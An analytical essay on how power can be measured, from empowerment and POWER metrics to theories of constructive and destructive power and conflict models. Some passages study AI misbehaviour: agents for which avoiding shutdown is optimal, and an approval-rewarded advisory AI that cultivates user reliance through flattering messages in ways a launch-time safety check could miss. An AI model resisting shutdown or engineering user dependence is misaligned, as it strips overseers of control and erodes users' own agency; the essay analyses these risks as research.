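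The last two measures can rank the two actors in opposite orders. If actor 2 succeeded 60 per cent of the time, its average success would be higher than actor 1's (0.6 against 0.5), but its empowerment would be lower (1.8 bits against 2). Its empowerment would exceed actor 1's only if its success rate were above two thirds. If it always succeeded, it would rank ahead on all three measures.

The drawback of leaving out goals is that empowerment counts every difference an actor can make, however trivial. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a robot that can give a person one of two sets of controls. The first lets the person reach any of their four possible goals. The second is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. Over three steps, the switches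 score 9 bits and the useful controls about 3.7. An analyst can exclude the switches from the calculation, and the equations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) include a term for doing so, which selects the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. But selecting them requires judging what matters to the agent, which is close to assuming goals.

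Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the actor gets the result it intended. The father in Dahl's example asks his son to mow the lawn, which always makes the son go swimming. If the son stays at home when his father says nothing, the father has a full bit of empowerment, because his words completely determine what the son does. But his success rate is zero as long as he misunderstands their effect.

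The two kinds of measure often disagree in less contrived settings as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on reaching goals, and the average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. If power means realising intentions, a measure of success is the better choice, provided the analyst can defend the list of goals.

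### The gap between ability and threat

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study whether AI agents would seek power. They proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. They also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results do not support fears that AI will permanently disempower humanity. An agent with more POWER can better achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Those fears are justified only if AI agents would pursue power even when doing so would cause a catastrophe, and POWER does not measure whether they would. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away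 with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count options. Suppose that, instead of a single off state, designers give an agent "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that going there tends to be optimal. Thorstad concludes that either the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The same problem arises when these measures are used to compare actors, because an actor's score can depend on how finely the analyst divides up the world.

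Thorstad's main argument is about what AI agents will want and doesn't settle what they could do. Turner and colleagues had cautioned that they did not know when seeking POWER would disempower others. People who worry about capability regardless of intentions can still use such a measure, but they also need to know how much power everyone else would have left. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each can bring about any outcome with certainty, so by his definition they all have absolute power at once, and no one has lost power to anyone else.

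### One person's loss of control

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* measures power from the side of the person who might lose it. In its model, an AI system can only give advice. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they had intended to do. An example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, finds that they are usually right, and a year later follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone. Reliance changes from one round to the next by this rule:

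new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a higher η. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow.

The paper defines the person's power as what they can guarantee:

W(x, ε) = the maximum over π of the minimum over σ of V

Here x is the state of the person's task, π is the person's own plan, made without using the advice, and σ is the AI's choice of messages. V is the value by the person's own standards, with later rounds discounted. W is the value of the person's best plan, assuming the AI picks the worst messages. When ε is zero, the messages have no effect, so W is what the person could achieve alone. If the AI can recommend anything the person could have done, W never rises as ε increases, whatever the person wants. In the simplest case, someone who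 would always choose a worthwhile task over an easy, worthless one can guarantee only a share 1 − ε of the full value.

W can fall even when the person is not yet worse off, because the AI's actual advice may be good. The paper therefore has a second measure, which compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now, given the AI's actual messages. This measure is the harm already done to the person's situation plus the reduction in what they can guarantee, minus a credit for helpful advice.

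An AI that users reward with approval may have a reason to build reliance. In a numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now and raises ε by 0.01 at first. This adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting 95 per cent as much as the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a session of 16, which is more. If the sessions never ended and reliance never faded, the AI would do best to keep building reliance until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

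These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't describe an actual product. They show why a safety check at launch could miss the problem, since the quantity it checks changes with use. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and wiping the AI's influence often enough removes the incentive to build that influence. Neither measure undoes harm already done. The model doesn't account for people who use advice to make better plans of their own, or for skills that fade from disuse.

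The paper rejects POWER for this purpose because it requires a distribution over goals, while this person has one set of wants. It rejects empowerment because a loss in bits doesn't show how much the person has lost by their own standards.

### Power across a population

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a metric that an AI system would try to raise. For each person, they square the probability of reaching each possible goal and add up the squares. The total, X, is roughly the number of goals the person can reach reliably, and its logarithm to base 2 is the person's power in bits. Squaring penalises unreliable success. If we count the eight projects as goals, actor 1 has an X of 4, or 2 bits, and actor 2 has an X of 2, or 1 bit. Their rules would also count the status quo as a goal, which raises actor 2 to about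 1.17 bits.

The metric penalizes inequality between people. It sums 1/X over everyone and negates the total, so a higher score is better. (A further exponent, for trade-offs over time, does not affect the ranking here.) Two people with an X of 4 each score −(1/4 + 1/4) = −0.5. If one has an X of 2 and the other 8, their total number of bits is the same, but they score −(1/2 + 1/8) = −0.625. Leaving someone with one option instead of two lowers their X from 2 to 1, and no gain to another person who already has at least two options can make up for it.

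However, the metric gives most weight to the weak and changes little with how far ahead the strong are. If the person with 8 rises to a million while the other stays at 2, power becomes far more concentrated, yet the score improves from −0.625 to about −0.5. This is deliberate. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) require that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. The score would fall if the powerful person used that position to take options from others, so the metric can detect the harm that concentration does, but it does not measure concentration itself.

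The 2025 experiment used a small grid world with only one simulated human, so it could not test how the metric handles inequality. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way without knowing the human's goal. The metric counts only human power, and the paper warns that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps.

### What it would take to measure a state or a company

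All of these measures need a model of the world that gives the probability of each result for each course of action. A government with 100 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than 10³⁰ combinations to choose from, even ignoring their order. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports that even in artificial environments, channel capacity takes so much computation that researchers often have to approximate it. Faster computers would help with the calculations, but nobody knows the probabilities. For example, few governments have tried to seize every bank in a rich country, so there is little evidence about how often it would work.

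An analyst must also decide which outcomes count as different and, when averaging success over many goals, how much weight to give each goal. If every option counted equally, a company that can choose among a thousand shades of packaging would rank as more powerful than one that can choose whether to supply a hospital.

Assumptions about how other people will respond may affect a measure of power most. A chief executive can close a factory if managers obey, workers don't occupy it and no court intervenes. Tarsney's pizza example takes everyone's willingness to comply as given, which would make this executive look very powerful. The advice model assumes the worst about the adviser, and a similar assumption about managers and courts would make the executive look nearly powerless. Neither assumption is realistic for a large organisation, and how people respond may change once they see what the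 executive is trying to do.

*A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) measures influence directly, as the weight one player's preferences have in another's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players betray each other as long as neither gives the other's preferences a weight above one sixth. Applying this measure to a cabinet or a board would require a common scale for everyone's preferences, which nobody has.

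Measurement is more feasible inside a single AI product. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the product's logs to compare how often users achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. This requires a record of each user's goals and whether they achieved them. Governments and companies keep no such record of their own goals, and their members often disagree about what they are.

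## The difference between constructive and destructive power

Constructive power is an actor's ability to create or sustain something it wants to exist. Destructive power is the ability to damage or end what others have, or to remove their options. The measures from decision theory and AI research don't distinguish between the two. An actor that can only turn a city's lights on could get the same score as one that can only turn them off.

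An actor can have a lot of one kind of power and very little of the other. Suppose an engineering firm has the line crews, surveyors, credit, and transformer contracts to build an electricity grid for a region of five million people within eight years. Six saboteurs with explosives and a good map could black out the region for a week, but they couldn't wire a single village. Under Goldman's conditionals, the firm has power over whether the region has a grid in eight years, and the saboteurs have power over whether it has electricity next Tuesday.

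The firm has constructive power but not destructive power, even though its engineers know the grid's weak points better than any saboteur. Directors who ordered an attack would need employees to carry it out, and most employees would refuse or call the police. In Morriss's terms, the firm has the ability to attack the grid but not the ableness. This would change if the firm also ran the control room, because one obedient operator could then open the switches.

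### Boulding's three faces of power

The economist Kenneth Boulding, a founder of peace research, divided power into three kinds in *Three Faces of Power* (1989). In *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power*, Gleditsch explains that destructive power is the ability to remove things people value, and productive power is the ability to create them. Integrative power is the ability to foster solidarity, which helps people act together.

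Boulding also described the behaviour typical of each kind of power. Irénées' *Integrative Power* (2013) describes the first as a threat, "do what I want or I will do something you don't want", and the second as an exchange, "do what I want and I will do something you want". With integrative power, people help because they love or respect whoever is asking.

Gleditsch notes that the kinds of power and the kinds of behaviour do not match perfectly. A slave owner uses threats to produce cotton, and an army may level a town without demanding anything from the people in it. *Notes on Power* lists Boulding's kinds as coercive, exchange and integrative power. Coercive power describes the slave owner's threats, but none of the three clearly fits the army, which destroys without trying to change anyone's behaviour.

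Boulding thought each kind of power normally needs the others. Armies rely on threats, but they also have to buy food, and soldiers fight well only if they trust one another. He also thought neither threats nor wealth could achieve much on a large scale without some legitimacy. The end of communist rule in Eastern Europe fits this view. Gleditsch points out that no clear change in military strength explains it.

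Boulding went further and argued that the leaders with the greatest impact on history relied mainly on integrative power. Irénées cites the founders of major religions, including Buddha, Jesus and Mohammed. This is weak evidence because it leaves out preachers whose followings died out. Gleditsch also criticizes Boulding for choosing examples selectively throughout the book and paying little attention to how to measure the three kinds of power.

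Integrative power does not need a separate category alongside constructive and destructive power. People create and sustain churches and trade unions, so the ability to build one is constructive. Solidarity also helps people destroy things. For example, the six saboteurs relied on a trust in one another that was harder to replace than their explosives.

### The power to hurt

Most people who destroy things want something other than the damage. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that causing pain gains nothing directly. Unless the aim is sport or revenge, it is useful only if somebody changes their behaviour to avoid it. He concluded that "the power to hurt is bargaining power".

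He contrasted this with brute force, which takes or removes something regardless of what the victim wants. American forces used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and the power to hurt when they raided Comanche villages to make other Comanches behave. The two differed in purpose, though the suffering may have looked much the same.

Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but it can achieve only what needs no cooperation. A police officer can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, the officer has to use a hold that hurts until he walks. Using violence to get a canal dug or a tax paid therefore depends on threats, which work best when nobody has to carry them out. Denmark came through the Second World War with little damage by European standards, yet Schelling held that violence made the Danes submit. Counting ruined buildings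 would therefore have failed to measure Germany's power over Denmark.

A threat works only if the victims understand the demand, believe that refusing will bring the damage and that complying will prevent it, and would lose less by complying than they would from the damage. The saboteurs might fail on any of these points. For example, if any one of the six could set off a bomb alone, the government would have little reason to pay the other five.

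The American bombing campaign that began in 1965 did enormous damage to North Vietnam but did not stop it from fighting. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* describes Schelling as an adviser on the campaign to John McNaughton, an assistant defence secretary. The article presumes that Schelling's ideas shaped what McNaughton expected of the bombing, though Schelling later denied any direct influence on policy. North Vietnam's leaders probably fought on because they cared more about winning the war than about what the bombs could destroy, an explanation that fits Schelling's own conditions.

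Schelling also observed that opposing strengths can cancel out, but pain does not. Two countries can devastate each other, even though their armies cannot both win. Shares of the world's destructive power can therefore be a misleading measure of concentration. If two states can each destroy the other and a third acquires a similar arsenal, the first two each drop from a half share to a third, but they can still do as much damage as before.

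### Whether the target can refuse

The German social work scholar Björn Kraus divided power, as Weber defined it, into two kinds. Instructive power is the chance to determine what another person does or thinks. Destructive power is the chance to reduce another person's opportunities. Kraus distinguishes them by whether the target can refuse. For example, a tenant can refuse to vote as the landlord says but cannot refuse to be locked out.

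The tenant can resist by calling a locksmith or going to court, and may win, but resisting is different from refusing. The test works better as a question of whether the actor needs the target's cooperation, which is close to Schelling's account of brute force. This version also explains how threats work. A tenant who hears "vote for my candidate or I will evict you" can refuse to vote that way but cannot refuse the eviction. The landlord uses destructive power so that refusing an instruction would harm the tenant.

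Instructive power differs from constructive power, and a person can exercise either without the other. A woman who digs a well on her own land constructs something without instructing anyone. A gang leader who tells a boy to smash a window is exercising instructive power, though nothing gets built. The table below applies the three accounts to the same four acts.

| Act | Boulding | Schelling | Kraus |
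|---|---|---|---|
| Building a grid | Productive power | Outside his contrast | Instructive power over the workers, who could refuse |
| Bombing a grid to stop an enemy's factories | Destructive power | Brute force | Destructive power |
| Threatening to bomb it unless the government pays | Destructive power, used as a threat | Power to hurt | Instructive power, backed by destructive power |
| Refusing a permit for a new grid | No obvious place | No obvious place | Destructive power, since the applicant loses an opportunity |

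Boulding's division is the closest match to constructive and destructive power. Schelling and Kraus explain how the ability to destroy turns into influence over people. None of the three distinguishes destroying a grid from preventing one from being built.

### Why breaking is often easier than building

A house that takes several man-years to build can burn down in an hour, and the arsonist needs only a box of matches. This example comes from the original preface to *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints in part. In *The Political Economy of Destructive Power*, Vahabi (2004) estimates that an ordinary high-school graduate can create no more than four or five thousand dollars of value a year, but could destroy a hundred times more as an extortionist. His figure for creative power is much too low for a rich country, but even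 someone who earns $50,000 a year could burn down a building worth ten times that in one night.

Some theorists build the difference into their definitions. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) defines a constructive action as one that uses one unit of an agent's power to give another agent more than one unit. A destructive action also uses one unit, but the victim loses more than a constructive action would have given them. This larger effect is an assumption of the model, so it is not evidence that destruction is easier.

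A complicated thing is easier to break than to build, mainly because the failure of any essential part is enough to stop it working. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and needs all of them. If a builder has a 99 per cent chance of getting each part right, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the machine works is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose a saboteur attacks every part of a working machine, with only a 1 per cent chance of breaking each. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The saboteur is more likely to succeed than the builder, despite being far less skilled.

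Destroying is easier than building for other reasons too. An arsonist supplies only a spark, because the energy that destroys the house is already in the wood. Saboteurs can choose when to attack a grid that its operators must keep running every hour of the year. Building on a large scale also takes thousands of willing people, so AI that could do their work could make constructive power easier for a small group to acquire.

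Engineers can remove much of the saboteur's advantage by adding backup parts. Suppose each of the 100 parts has a backup, and the machine stops only if a part and its backup both fail. If the saboteur still has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each item, the chance of breaking both items in a given pair is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance of stopping the machine falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Grid operators apply the same principle when they plan for the loss of any single line or generator. The calculation assumes that the two items in each pair fail independently, so backups help much less if the parts and their backups all depend on one control room or contain the same software fault.

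Hardening instead makes each part more difficult to break. A bank can spend a few days installing a vault that no burglar could open in a night. Repair also limits what saboteurs achieve. If engineers can restore power to a region within a week, saboteurs who want to keep it dark have to attack repeatedly and risk arrest each time. Keeping a region without electricity for a year may therefore be very hard, even if causing one blackout is easy.

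Things that copy themselves, or that people can easily copy, can be harder to destroy than to create. Anyone can post a document online, but a government that wants to erase it may have to find a million copies. One infected traveller could start a smallpox outbreak, but the final campaign to eradicate the disease took health workers around the world more than a decade. Things are easiest to destroy when they have many parts that depend on one another, spares are few and repairs are slow. Electricity grids have some of these weaknesses, but how many depends on how people build and run them.

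### Blocking without destroying

Vahabi counts strikes and deliberate exclusion as destructive power, along with war and terrorism. This is too broad for comparing actors, because it includes blocking power, which is the ability to stop others from achieving something by withholding consent or an input, without damaging anything. Strikers withhold their labour, and production can usually resume when they go back to work. Going back to work would not restore a factory they had blown up. Exclusion can be of either kind. A guild blocks a carpenter's career by refusing to admit them, but destroys an existing career if it expels a carpenter who is already a member.

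Voting rules make it possible to measure blocking power exactly. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed one index for a voter's power to prevent action and another for the power to initiate it. Both indices count coalitions. A coalition is any group of voters who might vote yes, including an empty group, and it is winning if it has enough votes to pass a motion.

- **Power to prevent** is the share of all winning coalitions that would lose if this voter left.
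- **Power to initiate** is the share of all losing coalitions that would win if this voter joined.

Suppose Ann has two votes, and Ben and Cara have one each. Three people can form eight coalitions. If a motion needs three votes, the winning coalitions are Ann and Ben, Ann and Cara, and all three together. Each of these coalitions would lose without Ann, so her power to prevent is 3/3 = 1. The five losing coalitions are nobody, Ann alone, Ben alone, Cara alone, and Ben with Cara. Ann could turn three of these into winners by joining, so her power to initiate is 3/5 = 0.6.

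Ben is essential to only one winning coalition, the one he forms with Ann, because Ann and Cara can win without him. His power to prevent is therefore 1/3. He can turn only one losing coalition, Ann alone, into a winning one, so his power to initiate is 1/5. Cara has the same scores.

If a motion needs all four votes, it passes only when all three people support it. Any one of them can block it, so everyone's power to prevent is 1. There are now seven losing coalitions, and each person can turn only one of them into a winning coalition, by joining the other two. Everyone's power to initiate is therefore 1/7.

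| Votes needed | Voter | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Chance of deciding the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 3/4 |
| 3 | Ben or Cara | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Anyone | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |

The last column gives a common single measure of voting power, the chance that a voter's choice decides the result if each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. The change of rule gives Ben a veto and takes away some of his ability to get anything passed, but his chance of deciding the result is 1/4 under both rules.

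The United Nations Security Council has a similar pattern. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If nobody abstains, a permanent member scores 1 for the power to prevent action and about 0.03 for the power to initiate it. The other members each score about 0.10 and 0.003, respectively. A permanent member can block a peacekeeping mission alone, but to start one it needs at least eight other votes and no veto from another permanent member.

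Coleman's indices are based on counting votes, regardless of what a motion would do. If the motion is to close a hospital, a voter with a veto can keep it open. But if the hospital's funding runs out every year unless a council renews it, a voter with a veto can close the hospital by blocking the renewal. Blocking power becomes destructive when people will lose something they already have unless every veto holder agrees to continue it.

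### Demolition, disease and the choice of baseline

Almost all building destroys something. Vahabi borrows Boulding's example of milling, which uses up wheat to make flour, and adds that a carpenter uses up wood to make a chair. A city may demolish a block of flats to build a better one. Critics could therefore object that the distinction depends on how someone describes an act, or on whether they approve of it. For example, few people would call the eradication of smallpox destructive, although its purpose was to wipe out a virus.

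Vahabi defines the terms without reference to approval, so a destructive act can be good and a creative one bad. He deals with description by separating destruction that is part of creating something from destruction for its own sake. But he equates the second kind with threats, which doesn't fit, because an extortionist who threatens to burn down a shop would rather be paid than burn it down.

A better reply is to ask whose options shrink compared with a baseline, which is what each person could have done if the actor had not acted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes this kind of comparison for a single person. It also relates the outcomes open to that person to the economist Amartya Sen's idea of welfare as the set of lives a person can actually choose. Tarsney's inclusion test can make the comparison precise. A person's options have shrunk if they can no longer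 produce some of the lotteries they could have produced at the baseline, and can produce no new ones.

A miller who grinds his own wheat uses constructive power, because he takes no options from anyone else. If he grinds a neighbour's seed corn without permission, the neighbour can no longer plant it, so the miller uses destructive power even though the machinery and the flour are the same. One project can involve both kinds of power. A city that demolishes occupied flats uses destructive power over the tenants and constructive power for the people who will live in the new building.

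The same test applies whether or not people approve of the outcome. The smallpox virus has no intentions, so it had no options to lose, and its eradication left people able to do more. Police who seize the saboteurs' explosives use destructive power because they remove an option from six people, even though nearly everyone would approve.

A test for destructive power has to cover what actors could do as well as what they have done. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* mentions the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, under which people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not that person does. An operator who could cut off a town's electricity at will has destructive power over the town even while supplying it.

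People can still disagree about the baseline. Suppose a company has lit a village's streets free of charge for thirty years and then stops. The villagers have lost something compared with last year, but nothing compared with a world in which the company never came. The choice of baseline may depend on what one thinks the company owes them, which can bring moral judgement back in. For measuring power, last year is the more useful baseline, because the villagers have bought no lamps of their own and the company could get a lot from them by threatening to switch off the lights.

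The test relies on inclusion, so it also cannot classify cases where people lose some options and gain others, as the tenants would if the city moved them to flats with a lift but no garden.

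## How building, seizing and destroying change who holds power

Using power changes how much of it the user and others have afterwards. A government that rebuilds an ally's ports may get back more in trade than it spent, while an army that shells a rival's factories uses up ammunition without gaining the factories. Two simple models describe these effects. In one, actors strengthen or weaken each other directly. In the other, they divide their effort between producing things and fighting over what everyone has produced.

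### Strengthening and weakening others

Michael Poulshock, of Drexel University's law school, built his model in *The Foundations of Political Realism* to put political realism into equations. Political realism is the theory that states compete for power because no authority above them keeps them safe. Poulshock deliberately defines power in a circular way, as the ability to affect other agents' power. Each agent has a size, which is the amount of power it holds, and in every round it divides that amount between itself and the others. The law of motion is:

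new sizes = (T ∘ M) × old sizes

- **T** is a table of the share of its power that each agent directs at itself and at each of the others. Help counts as positive and attack as negative.
- **M** is a table of multipliers: 1 for power that an agent keeps, 2 for constructive action (help) and 3 for destructive action (attack).
- **∘** means multiplying the two tables entry by entry.

With two agents, A's new size is what A kept, plus twice what B gave A, minus three times what B spent attacking A. The theory specifies only the order of these multipliers by size. Poulshock chose the values because they "seemed to give rise to the desired behavior", so they illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates.

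Suppose A and B both have a size of 10, and an agent that acts on the other uses a tenth of its power to do so. If they help each other, each keeps 9 and receives 1, which doubles to 2, so both end with 11. If A attacks and B spends nothing, A has 9 left and B loses 3, leaving it with 7. A's share of the total rises from 50 to 56 per cent, while the total falls from 20 to 16.

| A's action | B's action | A's size | B's size | Total | A's share |
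|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 11 | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| Keep | Keep | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Attack | Keep | 9 | 7 | 16 | 56% |
| Attack | Help | 11 | 6 | 17 | 65% |
| Attack | Attack | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% |

If A keeps attacking and B never responds, B has nothing left after four rounds. A then holds 100 per cent of the power, but its size is only about 6.6. Four rounds of mutual help would have brought A's size to 14.6.

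Whether A would want this depends on how much it cares about being ahead. Poulshock assumes that agents want to be powerful but also want others to be weak, and would rather face several small rivals than one large one. He scores an agent's position by raising its size to an exponent, which he sets at 2.25, and dividing by the sum of everyone's squared sizes. A then scores 0.91 after a round of mutual help and 1.08 after attacking a passive B. Each agent gets its best score for that round by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each scores only 0.78. Poulshock compares the two-agent case to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. An exponent above about 3.1 would make A prefer mutual help to the one-sided attack, because a higher exponent gives more weight to absolute size.

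With a multiplier of 3, attacking increases the attacker's share of power only if the victim is less than three times the attacker's size. If an agent of size 2 spends a tenth of its power attacking one of size 10, its share falls from 16.7 to 16.1 per cent. If an agent of size 4 does the same, its share rises slightly, from 28.6 to 29.0 per cent, which makes the distribution more equal. Destruction therefore concentrates power when the strong attack the weak, but can spread power when an agent of middling strength attacks the strongest.

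Helping others can also concentrate power. Suppose there are five agents of size 10. Each round, four of them each give a tenth of their power to the fifth, the hub, which splits a tenth of its own equally among them. After one round, the hub has 17 and the others have 9.5 each. After four rounds, the hub has 33 and the others have just over 10 each. Everyone is at least slightly stronger than at the start, and the hub's share has risen from 20 to 45 per cent without any violence. Poulshock found that each agent's ideal arrangement looks much like this, with itself as the hub, and he compares it to an empire with tributary states.

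He also used the model to study rebellions against a hub. Each agent that joins worsens the hub's position, but agents that stay out benefit from the fight without losing anything themselves. In his example, only the second-largest agent prefers a full rebellion to the old order. When the hub falls, the victors form a new hierarchy, so the rebellion changes who is at the top but doesn't disperse power for long. This is weak evidence about real rebellions, because the model has no rule for how agents choose what to do. Poulshock picked the moves himself, guided by what would raise each agent's score if nobody changed course afterwards.

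### Fighting over what others produce

Attackers in Poulshock's model never capture anything. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the opposite case, in which people fight to take what others have made. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he asked why poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, when one might expect the strong to grow stronger.

His model has two sides, and each divides its resources between productive effort and fighting effort. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

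1. Total output is the sum of the two sides' productive efforts.
2. Side 1's share of output is F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ), where F₁ and F₂ are the two fighting efforts.
3. Each side chooses the fighting effort that gives it the most output, taking the other side's choice as given.

The exponent m, the decisiveness of conflict, determines how much a side gains by fighting harder than its opponent. If one side puts in twice as much effort as the other, it gets two thirds of the output when m is 1 and four fifths when m is 2.

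Suppose the richer side has resources of 150, the poorer side has 50, and m is 1. Both sides then put 50 into fighting. The poorer side has nothing left for production, so total output is the richer side's remaining 100, and each side takes 50. Neither can do better by changing how much it puts into fighting. If either side could add one more unit, its share of output would rise by about half a percentage point, worth about 0.5, but output would fall by 1, and it would lose its half of that, also 0.5.

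The richer side has 75 per cent of the resources but gets only half the output. If nobody fought and each side kept what it made, the richer side would have 150 and the poorer side 50. The poorer side still gets 50 when they fight, so the richer side bears the entire loss from the conflict.

Hirshleifer's explanation is that poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, because they lose little by producing less and can take a lot of other people's output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's (2006) survey of this research, *Economics of Conflict*, gives the condition for the extreme result. When m is 1, both sides put the same effort into fighting as long as the poorer one has at least a third of the richer one's resources. If the resources are 180 and 20, the poorer side cannot match the richer side's effort, but it still takes 32 per cent of the output. Its share is 43, more than twice what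 it could have produced alone.

More decisive conflict helps the richer side. If m is 2 and the resources are again 150 and 50, the poorer side puts all 50 into fighting and would put in more if it could. The richer side does best by spending about 64 on fighting, which gives it 62 per cent of the output. But output falls to 86, so its share amounts to 53, only 3 more than before. For the richer side to get 75 per cent of the output, matching its share of the resources, m would have to be about 3.4.

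| Resources | Exponent m | Fighting efforts | Output | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 50 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 150 and 50 | 2 | 64 and 50 | 86 | 62% |
| 180 and 20 | 1 | 43 and 20 | 137 | 68% |

Being good at building can even be a disadvantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a more productive side fights less because it gives up more output for each unit of resources it puts into fighting. Suppose both sides have resources of 100, but side 1 makes four units of output from each unit of resources and side 2 makes only one. When m is 1, so that each side's share of the total output equals its share of the total fighting effort, side 1 produces over nine tenths of the output but keeps only a third of the total. On this account, constructive power gives an actor little control over what it builds unless something protects the result.

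The model exaggerates how exposed producers are. Heley (2022), who re-implements it under Hirshleifer's title, points out that all income goes into a common pool that either side can capture. In most countries, courts and police keep most income out of such a pool. The equal split also depends on adding the two sides' efforts together. If each side's work makes the other's more valuable, as it often does between trading partners, the poorer side has more reason to produce. Heley's version has a parameter for this, and when it is set so that output is (√E₁ + √E₂)², where E₁ and E₂ are the productive efforts, the richer side gets about 61 per cent instead of 50.

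The formula for the shares is also an assumption. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data. Under this formula, peace without weapons is impossible, because if neither side armed, either could take everything with a single rifle. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, under which an unarmed side would still keep something.

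He also noted that the share can instead be read as the probability of winning the whole prize. The two readings give the same average but very different distributions of power. Two evenly matched sides that divide the output each get half, but if they fight for all of it, each has an even chance of winning and one ends up with everything.

### Seizing is not destroying

In Hirshleifer's model, fighting lowers output because people who are fighting aren't producing, but everything they do produce goes to one side or the other, and none of it is destroyed. In Poulshock's model, an attack destroys the power that the victim loses, and the attacker also ends up with less than before.

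Seizing a rival's resources concentrates power more than destroying them does, as long as they are still useful to whoever takes them. An army that captures an oil field can usually pump the oil, but if it captures a research laboratory, the scientists may have left. For example, if A and B each have 10 units of power and A seizes 3 from B without losing any of its own, A ends up with 13 of the total 20, or 65 per cent. If A instead destroys 3 of B's units while losing 1 of its own, it ends up with 9 of 16, or 56 per cent.

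Wars usually involve both seizing and destroying. If the fighting between Hirshleifer's two sides also destroyed 40 per cent of the output, then with resources of 150 and 50 and an exponent of 1, each side would get 30 instead of 50. Both would therefore gain by agreeing to an equal split instead of fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list this kind of destruction among the reasons to settle, although each side would still arm to strengthen its position in the negotiations. They add that concern for the future can make war more likely, because a settlement has to be renegotiated repeatedly, while a victory may weaken the rival for decades.

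### When destructive power becomes cheap

Some technologies could let many people cause destruction while a few organisations do most of the building. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It lists new bioweapons and drone swarms among the resulting dangers, but also a takeover by whoever controls the most capable AI.

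The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger from cheap weapons before the recent advances in AI. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

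- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

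His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists did the research. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. Governments might ban glass and batteries and search people's homes, but many cities would probably still be destroyed.

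A weapon that is harder to make than this can still threaten civilisation if it does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a weapon that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape, but if it were a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

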